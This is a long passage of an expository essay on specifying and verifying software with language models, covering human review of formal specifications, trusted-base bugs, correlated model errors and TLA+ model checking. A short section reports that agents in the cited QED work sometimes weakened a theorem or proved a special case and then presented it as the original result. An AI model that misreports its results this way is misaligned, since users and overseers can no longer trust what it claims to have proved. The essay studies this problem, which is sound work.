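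For sorting, one such property is that a list already in order stays unchanged. This doesn't follow from "the output is in order", nor from the contract that allowed [1, 1, 1, 1], so the failed proof would point to the missing clause. Cedar's proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. One bug could make the validator run forever, and the team found it because Lean requires a proof that every such function finishes. But this method works only for consequences somebody thinks to state.

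The second check compares the Lean model with the Rust code. Every day, the team generates millions of policies and requests, runs both on them, and looks for cases where the answers differ. This exposed ten bugs, and testing properties of the Rust code directly exposed another eleven.

One of the ten bugs was in the model, which rejected `::`, a valid internet address. In another case, neither program was clearly at fault. An early version of Cedar had a string-length function, and the two programs measured length in different units. A letter with an accent can count as one character, two code points or three bytes, and nobody had decided which the function should return. The team removed the function because it confused users.

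Such a comparison can find only the bugs that its inputs trigger. At one stage, more than a third of the conditions in the generated policies were just "true" or "false", so the team wrote a better generator. Random testing still missed the validator bug that the termination proof had exposed, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. It also missed crashes on malformed policies, because the generator produced only well-formed ones. Nor can the comparison detect a mistake that the model and the production code share.

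### Requirements that appear nowhere

All these tests compare the specification with another record of what somebody wanted, such as examples, code, a description or a list of expected properties. None of them can find a requirement missing from every record. If a shop's description, program and tests all leave out the rule for damaged goods, a specification without it will match all three. Mutants won't help either, because they are altered copies of a program that lacks the rule.

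Software testers call a version of this the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding what the right output is. Donaldson considers it the intellectual link between fuzzing and formal methods.

Sun and colleagues did not test the case in which the code, the contract and the description all change in the same way. The result would be a correct version of a different program, and Clover's checks would give no reason to reject it. Such errors occur in practice. In nine of the 300 AuXSpec test problems, the postcondition and its executable version contained the same misunderstanding of the task. The theorem that the two agree was true in all nine, and an expert found the errors only by comparing the specifications with the original problem descriptions.

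## Whether people can review formal specifications

When a model drafts the specification and a checker accepts the proof, the main work left for people is to compare the specification with the original request, as the expert in the AuXSpec test did. In experiments, many people did this badly but were confident they had done it well.

### Misreadings of temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people read and write LTL. They first had 90 students write questions for one another, which brought out typical mistakes. They then gave the most revealing questions to three further groups. The table shows how many answers were wrong:

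| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading the formulas was much easier than writing them, which favours having a model write the draft. But the formulas were short, and the participants only had to restate them. A reviewer also has to decide whether the formula expresses what somebody needs.

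Many mistakes came from misunderstanding the operators. `p U q` requires q to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought q might never happen. Others thought p had to become false as soon as q became true. People also read a formula without `G` as applying at every step, although it applies only to the first.

Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, developed a tutor that adapts its exercises to such misconceptions. One of their examples is the sentence "The blue light turns on exactly once":

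```
looks right:  F (blue & X (G !blue))
is right:     !blue U (blue & X (G !blue))
```

The first formula means that the light is on at some step and off at every later step. A light that comes on at steps 1, 3 and 7 also satisfies it, because the light is on at step 7 and off afterwards. The second formula adds that the light must be off before that step. The first formula is wrong because it is too weak, so a circuit whose light flashes three times would pass verification.

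### Does this specification guarantee a win?

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that came closer to real review. The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to LTL. For example, `G[0,10] (speed < 5)` means the speed stays below 5 from time 0 to time 10. The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups.

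Each participant saw 30 capture-the-flag positions on a small grid, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

Participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid specifications but were wrong more than half the time on those that allowed a defeat. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed.

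Some participants saw a formula, while others saw indented English text or a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Training didn't help much either. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups: active practice with feedback, active practice without feedback, and no practice or feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier experiment, but the groups did not differ significantly, so the practice does not explain the improvement.

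Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims. None of the papers had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

### Judging assertions that a model wrote

Programmers can struggle to judge contracts even in a language they use every day. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions with a description and a postcondition that a GPT model had written, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. They recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and experience made no measurable difference.

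The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists, `a` and `b`, without repeats. Slightly simplified, the two postconditions were:

```
A:  every x in result is in a and in b,  and
    result == sorted(set(result))

B:  result == sorted([x for x in a
                      if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Postcondition B is wrong. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but B keeps both 1s from `a` and compares the result with [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw B noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw A accepted it.

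Postcondition A counted as correct because it never rejects a right answer. But it also accepts the empty list, as did the Dafny contract for the same task that experts had labelled "strong". So the experiment tested whether people notice unsound postconditions, which a verifier would often expose anyway, but not whether they notice incomplete ones, which are more dangerous. Participants also rated how fully each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs the postcondition could catch.

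If a model wrote 1,000 postconditions and 800 were right, then at the measured rates reviewers would accept roughly 591 of the right ones and 102 of the wrong ones. About 85% of the accepted postconditions would be right, compared with 80% before the review. Reviewers would also reject about 209 right ones along with 98 wrong ones. Participants spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question, so the whole review would take about 37 hours. A second reviewer would help less than if reviewers' errors were independent, because people tend to overlook the same errors. For example, nine out of ten participants accepted postcondition B.

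People took 123 seconds on average when they found an error and 97 when they missed it. Comments in English made them slower without making them more accurate. They took about 115 seconds with an accurate comment and about 94 with none. When a comment left out part of the postcondition, people were less accurate than with an accurate comment and more confident than with no comment.

Ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They did best when they could compare the postcondition with the description clause by clause, which makes a missing requirement, such as "all three are integers", easy to notice. Of the 12 answers that relied at least partly on intuition, seven were wrong.

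The postconditions came from older models, but newer models don't improve people's ability to read specifications. The functions were also short, and a larger system with many linked contracts would probably be harder to review.

There is less evidence about languages made for verification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students reviewed specifications of C functions and rated the model's drafts about as highly as the reference specifications. The ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a wrong draft. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, seven students succeeded in 85.7% of their Dafny tasks with a model's help. But the tasks came with tests that verified only if the contracts were right, so the students didn't have to judge the contracts on their own.

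### Why short statements can be hard to read

Comparing clauses works only if the words in the statement mean what the reader thinks they mean. In "the sorted price list is in order", for example, "in order" depends on a definition of "at most", which depends on how the program stores prices. If it stores them as text, "10" comes before "9". A reviewer has to read definitions two or three layers down to find this out.

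The order of the quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", can change the meaning completely:

```
for every account, there is a key that opens it
there is a key that, for every account, opens it
```

The first statement is true of any bank where each customer has a key, while the second requires a master key. Written in symbols, the two statements differ only in the order of their parts.

Reviewers can miss preconditions that look like technical details. Bugrara proved that a small Ethereum program returns the length of the data it receives. The prover needed an upper limit on that length, and Bugrara could not quickly work out the largest one that would work, so he chose 2^16 bytes, as an earlier project had. The proof does not cover longer inputs. The limit is one line among the conditions on the input, and a reader could easily take it for a formality.

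Libraries have conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input, and dividing a number by zero gives zero. So a rule that the average price per item is below 50 holds for any order with no items, whatever its total. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who wants to rule out overdrafts might therefore write:

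```
balance - withdrawal ≥ 0
```

If both are natural numbers, this is true for every withdrawal, however large.

A better notation might remove some of these traps, but there is little evidence either way. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment with five properties, each written in Lean, in another formal language and in neutral mathematical notation. The experiment includes the neutral version because readers may find Lean easier simply from having seen more of it.

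### Questions about examples

A tool can ask people about a particular case instead of asking them to read a formula. Lahiri gives the request "remove duplicates" as an example. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader may expect [1, 2, 3, 4], while another may expect [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. Asking "Should the result be [1, 3, 4]?" shows which reading is meant, but asking about [1, 2, 3] would not, because both readings leave that list unchanged.

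Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, automated this in a system called TiCoder:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. With five programs, a split of two and three is better than one and four.
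4. The user decides whether the test is right.
5. The system discards the programs that disagree with the user, and repeats the process if necessary.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. They had to find the correct program among up to five suggestions:

| What the assistant did | Correct answers | Average time | Cognitive load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
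| Showed five programs | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| First asked whether two tests were right | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| First asked for the right output in two tests | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests doubled the share of correct answers. Supplying the expected output instead raised the share from 40% to 64%, but that improvement was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. Supplying the output was also riskier, because a wrong output makes the system discard every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. When the assistant proposed 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone agreed, but when people had to supply the answer, half of them wrote 3.

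These programmers were choosing between programs, but the same kind of question can separate two candidate specifications. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the idea to temporal logic. The user only labels sequences of events, such as a delivery robot's movements, as acceptable or not, and each label rules out every formula inconsistent with it. The method can start from millions of formulas. If each answer halved the candidates, twenty answers would reduce a million formulas to one. But a user who gave a wrong answer one time in twenty would have only a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. The paper illustrates the method with a simulated user, so it doesn't show how often real users would make mistakes. The questions also can't reveal an error that all the candidates share.

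Counterexamples work in a similar way. When Kaufman and Murali's ten programmers judged a postcondition to be wrong, they worked through a failing example in 18 of 29 cases, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A tool could show them one before they suspected anything. The STL Debugger, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates example signals for a formula so its author can see what the formula allows. The researchers used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful, but they were trained in logic and did not measure how much it helped.

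A model can also ask questions in words. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 ask up to three or up to ten questions about each of the 189 VERINA tasks and then write a clearer description, which a second model turned into a Lean specification. With GPT-5.6 as the second model, the share of correct specifications rose from 59.3% to as much as 65.6%. When Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the Lean specifications, the share fell slightly, mostly because the postconditions got worse. A simulated developer with access to the reference specification answered the questions. Real users might give less helpful answers, since many won't have decided what should happen in unusual cases.

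Another way to reduce the work is to keep statements small and build them on definitions that many projects share. Reviewers then have to check a definition such as "in order" only once, and errors in it are more likely to be found because many people use it. Similarly, Lahiri argues that one good class invariant, which describes what must always be true of a data structure, can replace hundreds of contracts for single functions. This should make review easier, but no experiment seems to have measured by how much.

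### Is it enough to judge the statement?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that reviewers should ignore proofs. Once a proof is formal, Lean can check it without human effort, so reviewers only need to judge whether the theorem, with its definitions and assumptions, is the intended one. QEDBench, a benchmark that measures how well models grade proofs written in ordinary prose, took over 1,000 hours of expert grading. Miranda criticises it because those hours went into checking proofs, which a proof checker could do.

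This is hard to dispute for long machine-written proofs, but a proof can contain clues about its statement. If a theorem about a complicated program has a three-line proof, or the proof never uses an important assumption, the statement may be weaker than it looks. The proof for the sorting program that returns the empty list was suspiciously short. A tool can report such clues, so people still don't have to read the proof.

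The experiments are a more serious problem for the proposal. Miranda is probably right about which text people should judge, but if they accept half of the wrong statements, their approval is weak evidence that a statement is right. One response is to let machines do more of the reviewing. Lahiri argues that automated measures can match or outdo experts at judging specifications. In one collection, they exposed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed.

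Language models may also be better than people at the tedious parts of reading specifications, such as following definitions through several layers. In *SaltBench* (2026), a Gemini model read Lean files that it had not written. In one task, the specification's own definition had been removed from the file, and the model had to decide whether a given output met the specification. It answered 137 of 138 questions correctly, and the remaining answer was unreadable. In another, it had to identify which of eight definitions the main part of the file used, directly or through helpers, and it was right about 97% of the time. But neither task required the model to judge whether a specification was the right one, and the test used only one model as the reader.

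According to Miranda, QEDBench found that model judges are lenient and reward proofs that look authoritative, and that better prompts don't fix this. Miranda adds that several judges can agree and all be wrong, whereas a kernel's result is not a matter of opinion. Even a model that interprets a formula perfectly can't check whether the formula matches what the user wants unless the user has told it what that is.

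So it makes sense for models to search for doubtful cases and for people to decide them. For the blue light, a model could compare the two formulas and find a sequence in which the light comes on twice. The user could then decide whether that is allowed, without reading either formula.

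## Whether specifications drafted by models only move the trust problem

People miss many errors in formal statements, so it matters where the statements come from. If a language model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, a sceptic can argue as follows:

1. The proof checker guarantees that the code meets the specification.
2. A language model wrote the specification.
3. Nobody can prove that the specification matches what people want.
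4. So people who no longer have to trust a model's code have to trust a model's specification instead, and are no better off.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept most of this argument in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. They write that automatically turning a request into a formal specification "only relocates the trust problem", but they also propose a way to make the specification more trustworthy. If that is possible, the argument's last step doesn't follow, because relocating the trust problem can also make it smaller. The earlier steps also need qualifying, starting with the guarantee.

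### Bugs outside the proof

A proof guarantees something about a running program only if the rest of the trusted base is right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
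|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program repeated the condition of the branch it stood in, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success |
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before it had safely saved the new one |
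| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

It is impressive that no protocol bugs were found in the verified systems, because distributed protocols are hard to implement. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The code around the proof was much less reliable, and nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer could make a server crash or hang. But the specifications, connecting layers and auxiliary tools usually came to only a few hundred lines, and the researchers' tests for these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

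The other specification bug was in IronFleet, whose specification had no rule against carrying out a request twice. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap but did not consider it a bug. They had proved that the system was "linearizable", a standard term for behaving like a single server, and they understood the term not to cover duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues thought most applications would expect it to cover them. The developers added a comment to the source code to clarify this.

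The buffer overflow was further from the proof, in the Lean runtime beneath lean-zip. When a Lean program asks for an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. It stores this sum in 64 bits, so the sum wraps round to a small number if *n* is close to 2^64. As kirancodes.me explains, a ZIP file can list an entry's size as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and read the file's data past the end of them. No improvement to lean-zip's specification would have exposed this, because in Lean's logic an array always has room for its contents. But a single repair to the runtime fixes the problem for every Lean program.

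The proof checker is also shared, so extra work on it benefits everyone who uses Lean. After researchers found several bugs in Lean's kernel in August 2026, its developers added four more kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude, heavily supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into machine code. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to contain the same bug, so checking a proof with both versions is safer than checking it with either alone.

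In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of writing a real proof, except when somebody explicitly asked it to. Some people had worried that agents would do this.

De Moura says in an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only the kernel. That is right as far as the validity of the proof is concerned. Trusting a compiled program also requires trusting the compiler and the runtime, and neither they nor the kernel can establish that the theorem is the one somebody wanted.

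### Why a proof never reaches the world

Brian Cantwell Smith made this last point in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), long before language models could draft specifications. He argued that a program deals with the world only through a model of it, and that every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, which is another formal description based on a model, so the proof can't show whether that model fits the world. In Smith's example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification.

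James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, from a program running on a physical machine. Mathematics can establish what follows from axioms about the machine, but only observation can show whether those axioms hold for a particular machine. Fetzer concluded that verification can't guarantee how a running program will perform. Researchers in the field replied, some of them angrily, that he was attacking a claim they did not make.

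The lean-zip overflow is a good example of Fetzer's argument, since the proof assumed that the runtime behaves as Lean's logic describes. IronFleet's duplicate requests fit Smith's argument better, because the issue was what people expected from the system.

Both arguments apply to every specification, whoever wrote it. The seL4 team, for example, could not prove that its abstract specification described the kernel people wanted. So the impossibility of a proof is no reason to trust a model's specification less than a person's, and it does not rule out other evidence. Examples, mutants and a second version can show that a specification is wrong, and a panel of reviewers can look for what those checks missed, which is how Ma and colleagues grade the specifications that agents write for SWE-Proof.

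Hansen (2026) gives the old limit a mathematical form in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. He argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If so, no computer program could faithfully translate every text into Lean. This result is about all possible texts, and people can still check a particular short statement, just as they regularly prove that particular programs stop although no method works for every program.

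Hansen also examines OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. The mismatch matters to anyone relying on the prose, but if the Lean theorem is stated correctly, it holds whether or not the prose argument works.

### How much there is to trust

One reply to the sceptic is that a specification may be much shorter than the code. Cedar's Lean model has about a ninth as many lines as the production program, and the theorem that a fuzz test never crashes takes only a few lines. This reply is weak for a refund program, whose specification is nearly as long as its code. It is also weaker when the theorem's statement needs many definitions.

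Mathematics has extreme cases in both directions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, includes this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The Lean statement means that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this on reading the line. Even if nobody did, the mistake would do little harm, because the statement is false and no prover could prove it.

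A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, is much harder to check because it rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed mathematics library. Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fall outside the list's infinite families. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

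The author considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some mistakes. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. An entry that accidentally covered all finite simple groups would make it trivial. As with software contracts, a successful proof is good evidence that the statement isn't unsound, but no evidence that it is complete.

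### Theorems that were not the intended ones

Weak statements occur in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with such code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

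In other cases, the statement was wrong before the prover started. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems. The problem is whether, for sets of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 7, every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of them. The Lean version allowed the zeroth power of each number, which is 1. A version that Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996 excludes zeroth powers and is much harder, and Aristotle's proof did not settle it. Erdős's later wording was ambiguous about whether zeroth powers were allowed. Aristotle had proved the statement it was given, but mathematicians still had to work out which version of the problem it had solved.

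A model can also change the problem. *QED* (2026), on a system of agents that prove open problems in ordinary mathematical prose, reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, and then presented the result as the original theorem. This is like proving that a program sorts lists that have no repeated numbers and reporting that it sorts every list. A harness can prevent this substitution by freezing the theorem, as the Lean and Rocq harnesses do, but only if somebody has already approved a formal version.

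When a model drafts the specification, repeated attempts at a proof can make it worse. Wang and colleagues gave models a written requirement together with C code that might be wrong. In one procedure, the model first worked out the contract from the requirement alone. It then used the verifier's messages to revise the full specification for up to three rounds, while a judging model decided when to stop. The procedure helped overall, and for incorrect programs it raised the share of specifications that correctly exposed the bug from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5's results were best after the first round and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that further revision can move a specification towards what the faulty code does.

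### Two descriptions and one misunderstanding

The best reply to the sceptic, which holds however long the specification is, is that a verified component can violate a property somebody meant to specify only if there are two mistakes, one in the code and one in the specification or the verifier. Fonseca and colleagues point out that the second mistake must also hide the first. They think this helps explain why they found no protocol bugs.

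Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and gets 100 of them wrong. It also writes a specification for each, which accepts the program if it is right. The table shows what happens if the specifications accept different shares of the wrong programs:

| Wrong programs that the specifications accept | Wrong programs that escape | Wrong programs among all those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 1,000 | 1.1% |
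| 60% | 60 of 1,000 | 6.3% |
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

One might hope for the first row if mistakes in the code and the specification are unrelated. The second is more realistic if the same misunderstanding often affects both. The sceptic is right only in the last row, where verification achieves nothing. In the second row, trust moves to the specification, but the risk also falls by 40%.

It helps to separate misunderstandings from slips. If a model thinks "remove duplicates" means removing every number that occurs twice, it will probably make that mistake in both the code and the specification. If it merely forgets the last element in a loop, the specification will usually catch the error. Let *m* be the share of wrong programs that come from a misunderstanding, and assume that the specification accepts all of these. Let *e* be the share of the other wrong programs that it accepts.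 The total share it accepts is then

```
m + (1 − m) · e
```

With *e* = 10%, the total reaches 60% when *m* is about 56%. Specifications that caught every slip would reduce the escapes only from 60 to 56, while halving the number of misunderstandings would reduce them to 32. If models stopped making slips but misunderstood requests as often as before, only 56 of the 1,000 programs would be wrong, and all 56 would pass. Under these assumptions, the specification becomes less useful as a check on the code as models make fewer slips.

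Wang and colleagues' experiment gives some real figures. The incorrect programs were people's wrong answers in programming contests, and the models saw this code while writing the specification. The table counts only specifications with valid syntax. The last column applies each model's results to a collection in which 10% of programs are wrong:

| Model | Incorrect programs verified | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs among all those verified |
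|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 727 (4.5%) | 126 of 384 (32.8%) | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 of 513 (13.5%) | 78 of 253 (30.8%) | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 490 (16.9%) | 73 of 269 (27.1%) | 6.5% |

For every model, more of the specifications that let a bug through had followed the faulty code than were too weak. For GPT-5.5, 27 had followed the code and 6 were too weak. Following the faulty code is the most direct kind of shared error, since the model could read the mistake in the code it was supposed to check.

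The low rates for GPT-5.5 are less reassuring than they look, because the verifier also rejected two thirds of the correct programs. The models ran without extended reasoning, and the solvers had 30 seconds. For 156 other incorrect programs, GPT-5.5's specification accepted at least 60% of the test runs that gave a wrong answer, but the proof failed anyway. Some of these proofs may have failed only because a loop invariant was missing or the solver ran out of time. In those cases, a better prover would verify the incorrect program, so making proofs easier to find also removes some accidental protection.

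Hiding the code from the model prevents direct copying, but a model can still misread the task the same way more than once. Dai and colleagues had two small models write many specifications for the same programming tasks. When two specifications from the same model were both wrong, they were wrong in exactly the same way 25% of the time on an easier set of tasks and 10% on a harder set. A specification can be wrong in many ways, so unrelated mistakes would rarely match.

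One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the answer is position 1, counting from 0. Of the 30 specifications one model wrote, eight wrongly allowed −1 for every list, and only five were right. The wrong version was the most common, so a system that chose by frequency would select it and accept a faulty program that never looks at position 1.

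Using a second model as a reviewer helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially between models that share a developer or base architecture. It also found a higher correlation among more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when the coding and reviewing models come from the same family, the two together therefore miss almost as much as either would alone.

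Agreement between models can be weak evidence that they are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which one. The failure of the vote is more relevant to specifications than the 87% figure, which can't be transferred to them because some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few answers to choose from.

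### When two specifications disagree

Disagreement between two specifications is more useful than agreement, because it means that at least one of them is wrong or that the request has more than one reading. Dai and colleagues try to provoke disagreement with a system that collects ten draft specifications, cuts them into fragments, and builds two small formal languages from the fragments. Both languages can express all the drafts, but the same specification has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

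With the better of the models on the easier tasks, 81% of the specifications the system accepted passed the researchers' tests for correctness, compared with 70% for voting, which picks the most common version, and 49% without any selection. In exchange, the system accepts nothing for most tasks. Across all the models, it accepted a specification for 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while voting did so for 73% and 49%. But the first drafts contained a correct specification for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones, so voting must often have accepted a wrong one, which is much worse than accepting none for someone who intends to rely on a proof.

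Using the two languages reduced the rate at which two wrong specifications coincided from 25% to 22% on the easier tasks and from 10% to 6% on the harder ones, but it did not make the errors independent.

In one case, the disagreement revealed a gap in the request, which was to decide whether a second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a first word. A rotation moves letters from the front to the back, so "bca" is a rotation of "abc". The request didn't specify the answer for an empty second word. When the model wrote specifications in the ordinary way, 13 of the 22 usable ones required "true" for this case and two required "false". A vote would have chosen "true", and nobody would have noticed the gap. In one of the new languages, eight of the ten specifications required "false", while in the other all ten required "true".

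Neither the solver nor the model can determine which is right. The benchmark's answer is "true", but another user might reasonably want "false". The disagreement gives the user a short question to answer about a single case.

Some misunderstandings cause no disagreement between drafts. The system failed on 216 tasks, and in 39% of them it had accepted a wrong specification. In most of these cases, none of the first drafts was right, and the drafts tended to be more alike than in other tasks without a correct draft. The model had misread the request consistently, so further drafts from it would probably have agreed too. An example the user had worked out by hand could still have exposed the error, because it would not have come from the model.

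## Writing specifications to improve a design

People who work out an example by hand have to decide what the system should do in that case, and may discover they had never thought about it. Writing a whole specification involves many such decisions, so it often exposes mistakes in the design. A specification can therefore be worth writing even if nobody proves anything afterwards.

In 1996, Jackson and Wing, in *Lightweight formal methods*, argued for using formal modelling and automatic analysis selectively, to find design errors rather than to prove all the code correct. They considered full verification too expensive outside safety-critical work. A proof usually cost about ten times as much as the specification, and many projects could not even afford the specification. They proposed saving effort in four ways:

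- Use a specification language that tools can analyse, even if it can't express everything.
- Model only the parts of the system where a mistake would be a serious risk.
- Use analysis that finds errors reliably, even if it can't prove that there are none.
- Write several partial specifications of a large system, and check that they are consistent.

Jackson and Wing argued that engineers can think precisely about sets and functions without a formal language, but that a machine can search a design for errors only if the description is formal. If they are right, much of the benefit of a formal specification should come from the tool that searches it rather than from writing it.

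### A lock with two processes

Two languages for this kind of work are TLA+, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed, and Alloy. A TLA+ specification contains the properties the system should have and a model of what it can do. The model consists of variables, their starting values, and the actions that can change them.

Suppose two processes share a file, and a variable called `lock` is supposed to keep them from changing it at the same time. A process looks at the lock and, if it is free, takes it and opens the file. In simplified notation, the specification is:

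```
start:      lock = free, both processes are outside

Check(p):   if p is outside and lock = free,  p becomes ready
Enter(p):   if p is ready,                    p goes inside, lock = taken
Leave(p):   if p is inside,                   p goes outside, lock = free

invariant:  the two processes are never both inside
```

TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, tries every possible action from the starting state, then every action from each new state, and so on:

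| Steps from the start | New states (lock, process 1, process 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (free, outside, outside) |
| 1 | (free, ready, outside), (free, outside, ready) |
| 2 | (taken, inside, outside), (taken, outside, inside), (free, ready, ready) |
| 3 | (taken, inside, ready), (taken, ready, inside) |
| 4 | (taken, inside, inside) |

After four steps, both processes are inside. TLC reports those steps, in which both processes check the lock while it is free and then both enter. A test could easily miss this, because it happens only if one process checks the lock in the short gap between the other's check and entry.

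Many processors have an instruction that checks and takes a lock in one step. If the model represents this instruction as a single action, only three states are reachable, and the invariant holds in all of them. TLC visits every reachable state, so nobody has to find an inductive invariant. However, the result covers only two processes, and larger models can have hundreds of millions of states.

A careful writer might find the bug without running TLC, because writing down the actions means deciding whether checking the lock and taking it are one step or two. But if the writer carelessly models them as one step, TLC will find no error even though the program has the bug.

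The model also has no action for a crash. If a process crashes while holding the lock, the lock stays taken forever. The invariant still holds, because it is a safety property and only rules out bad states. To detect the problem, the writer needs a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens, such as a waiting process getting the lock.

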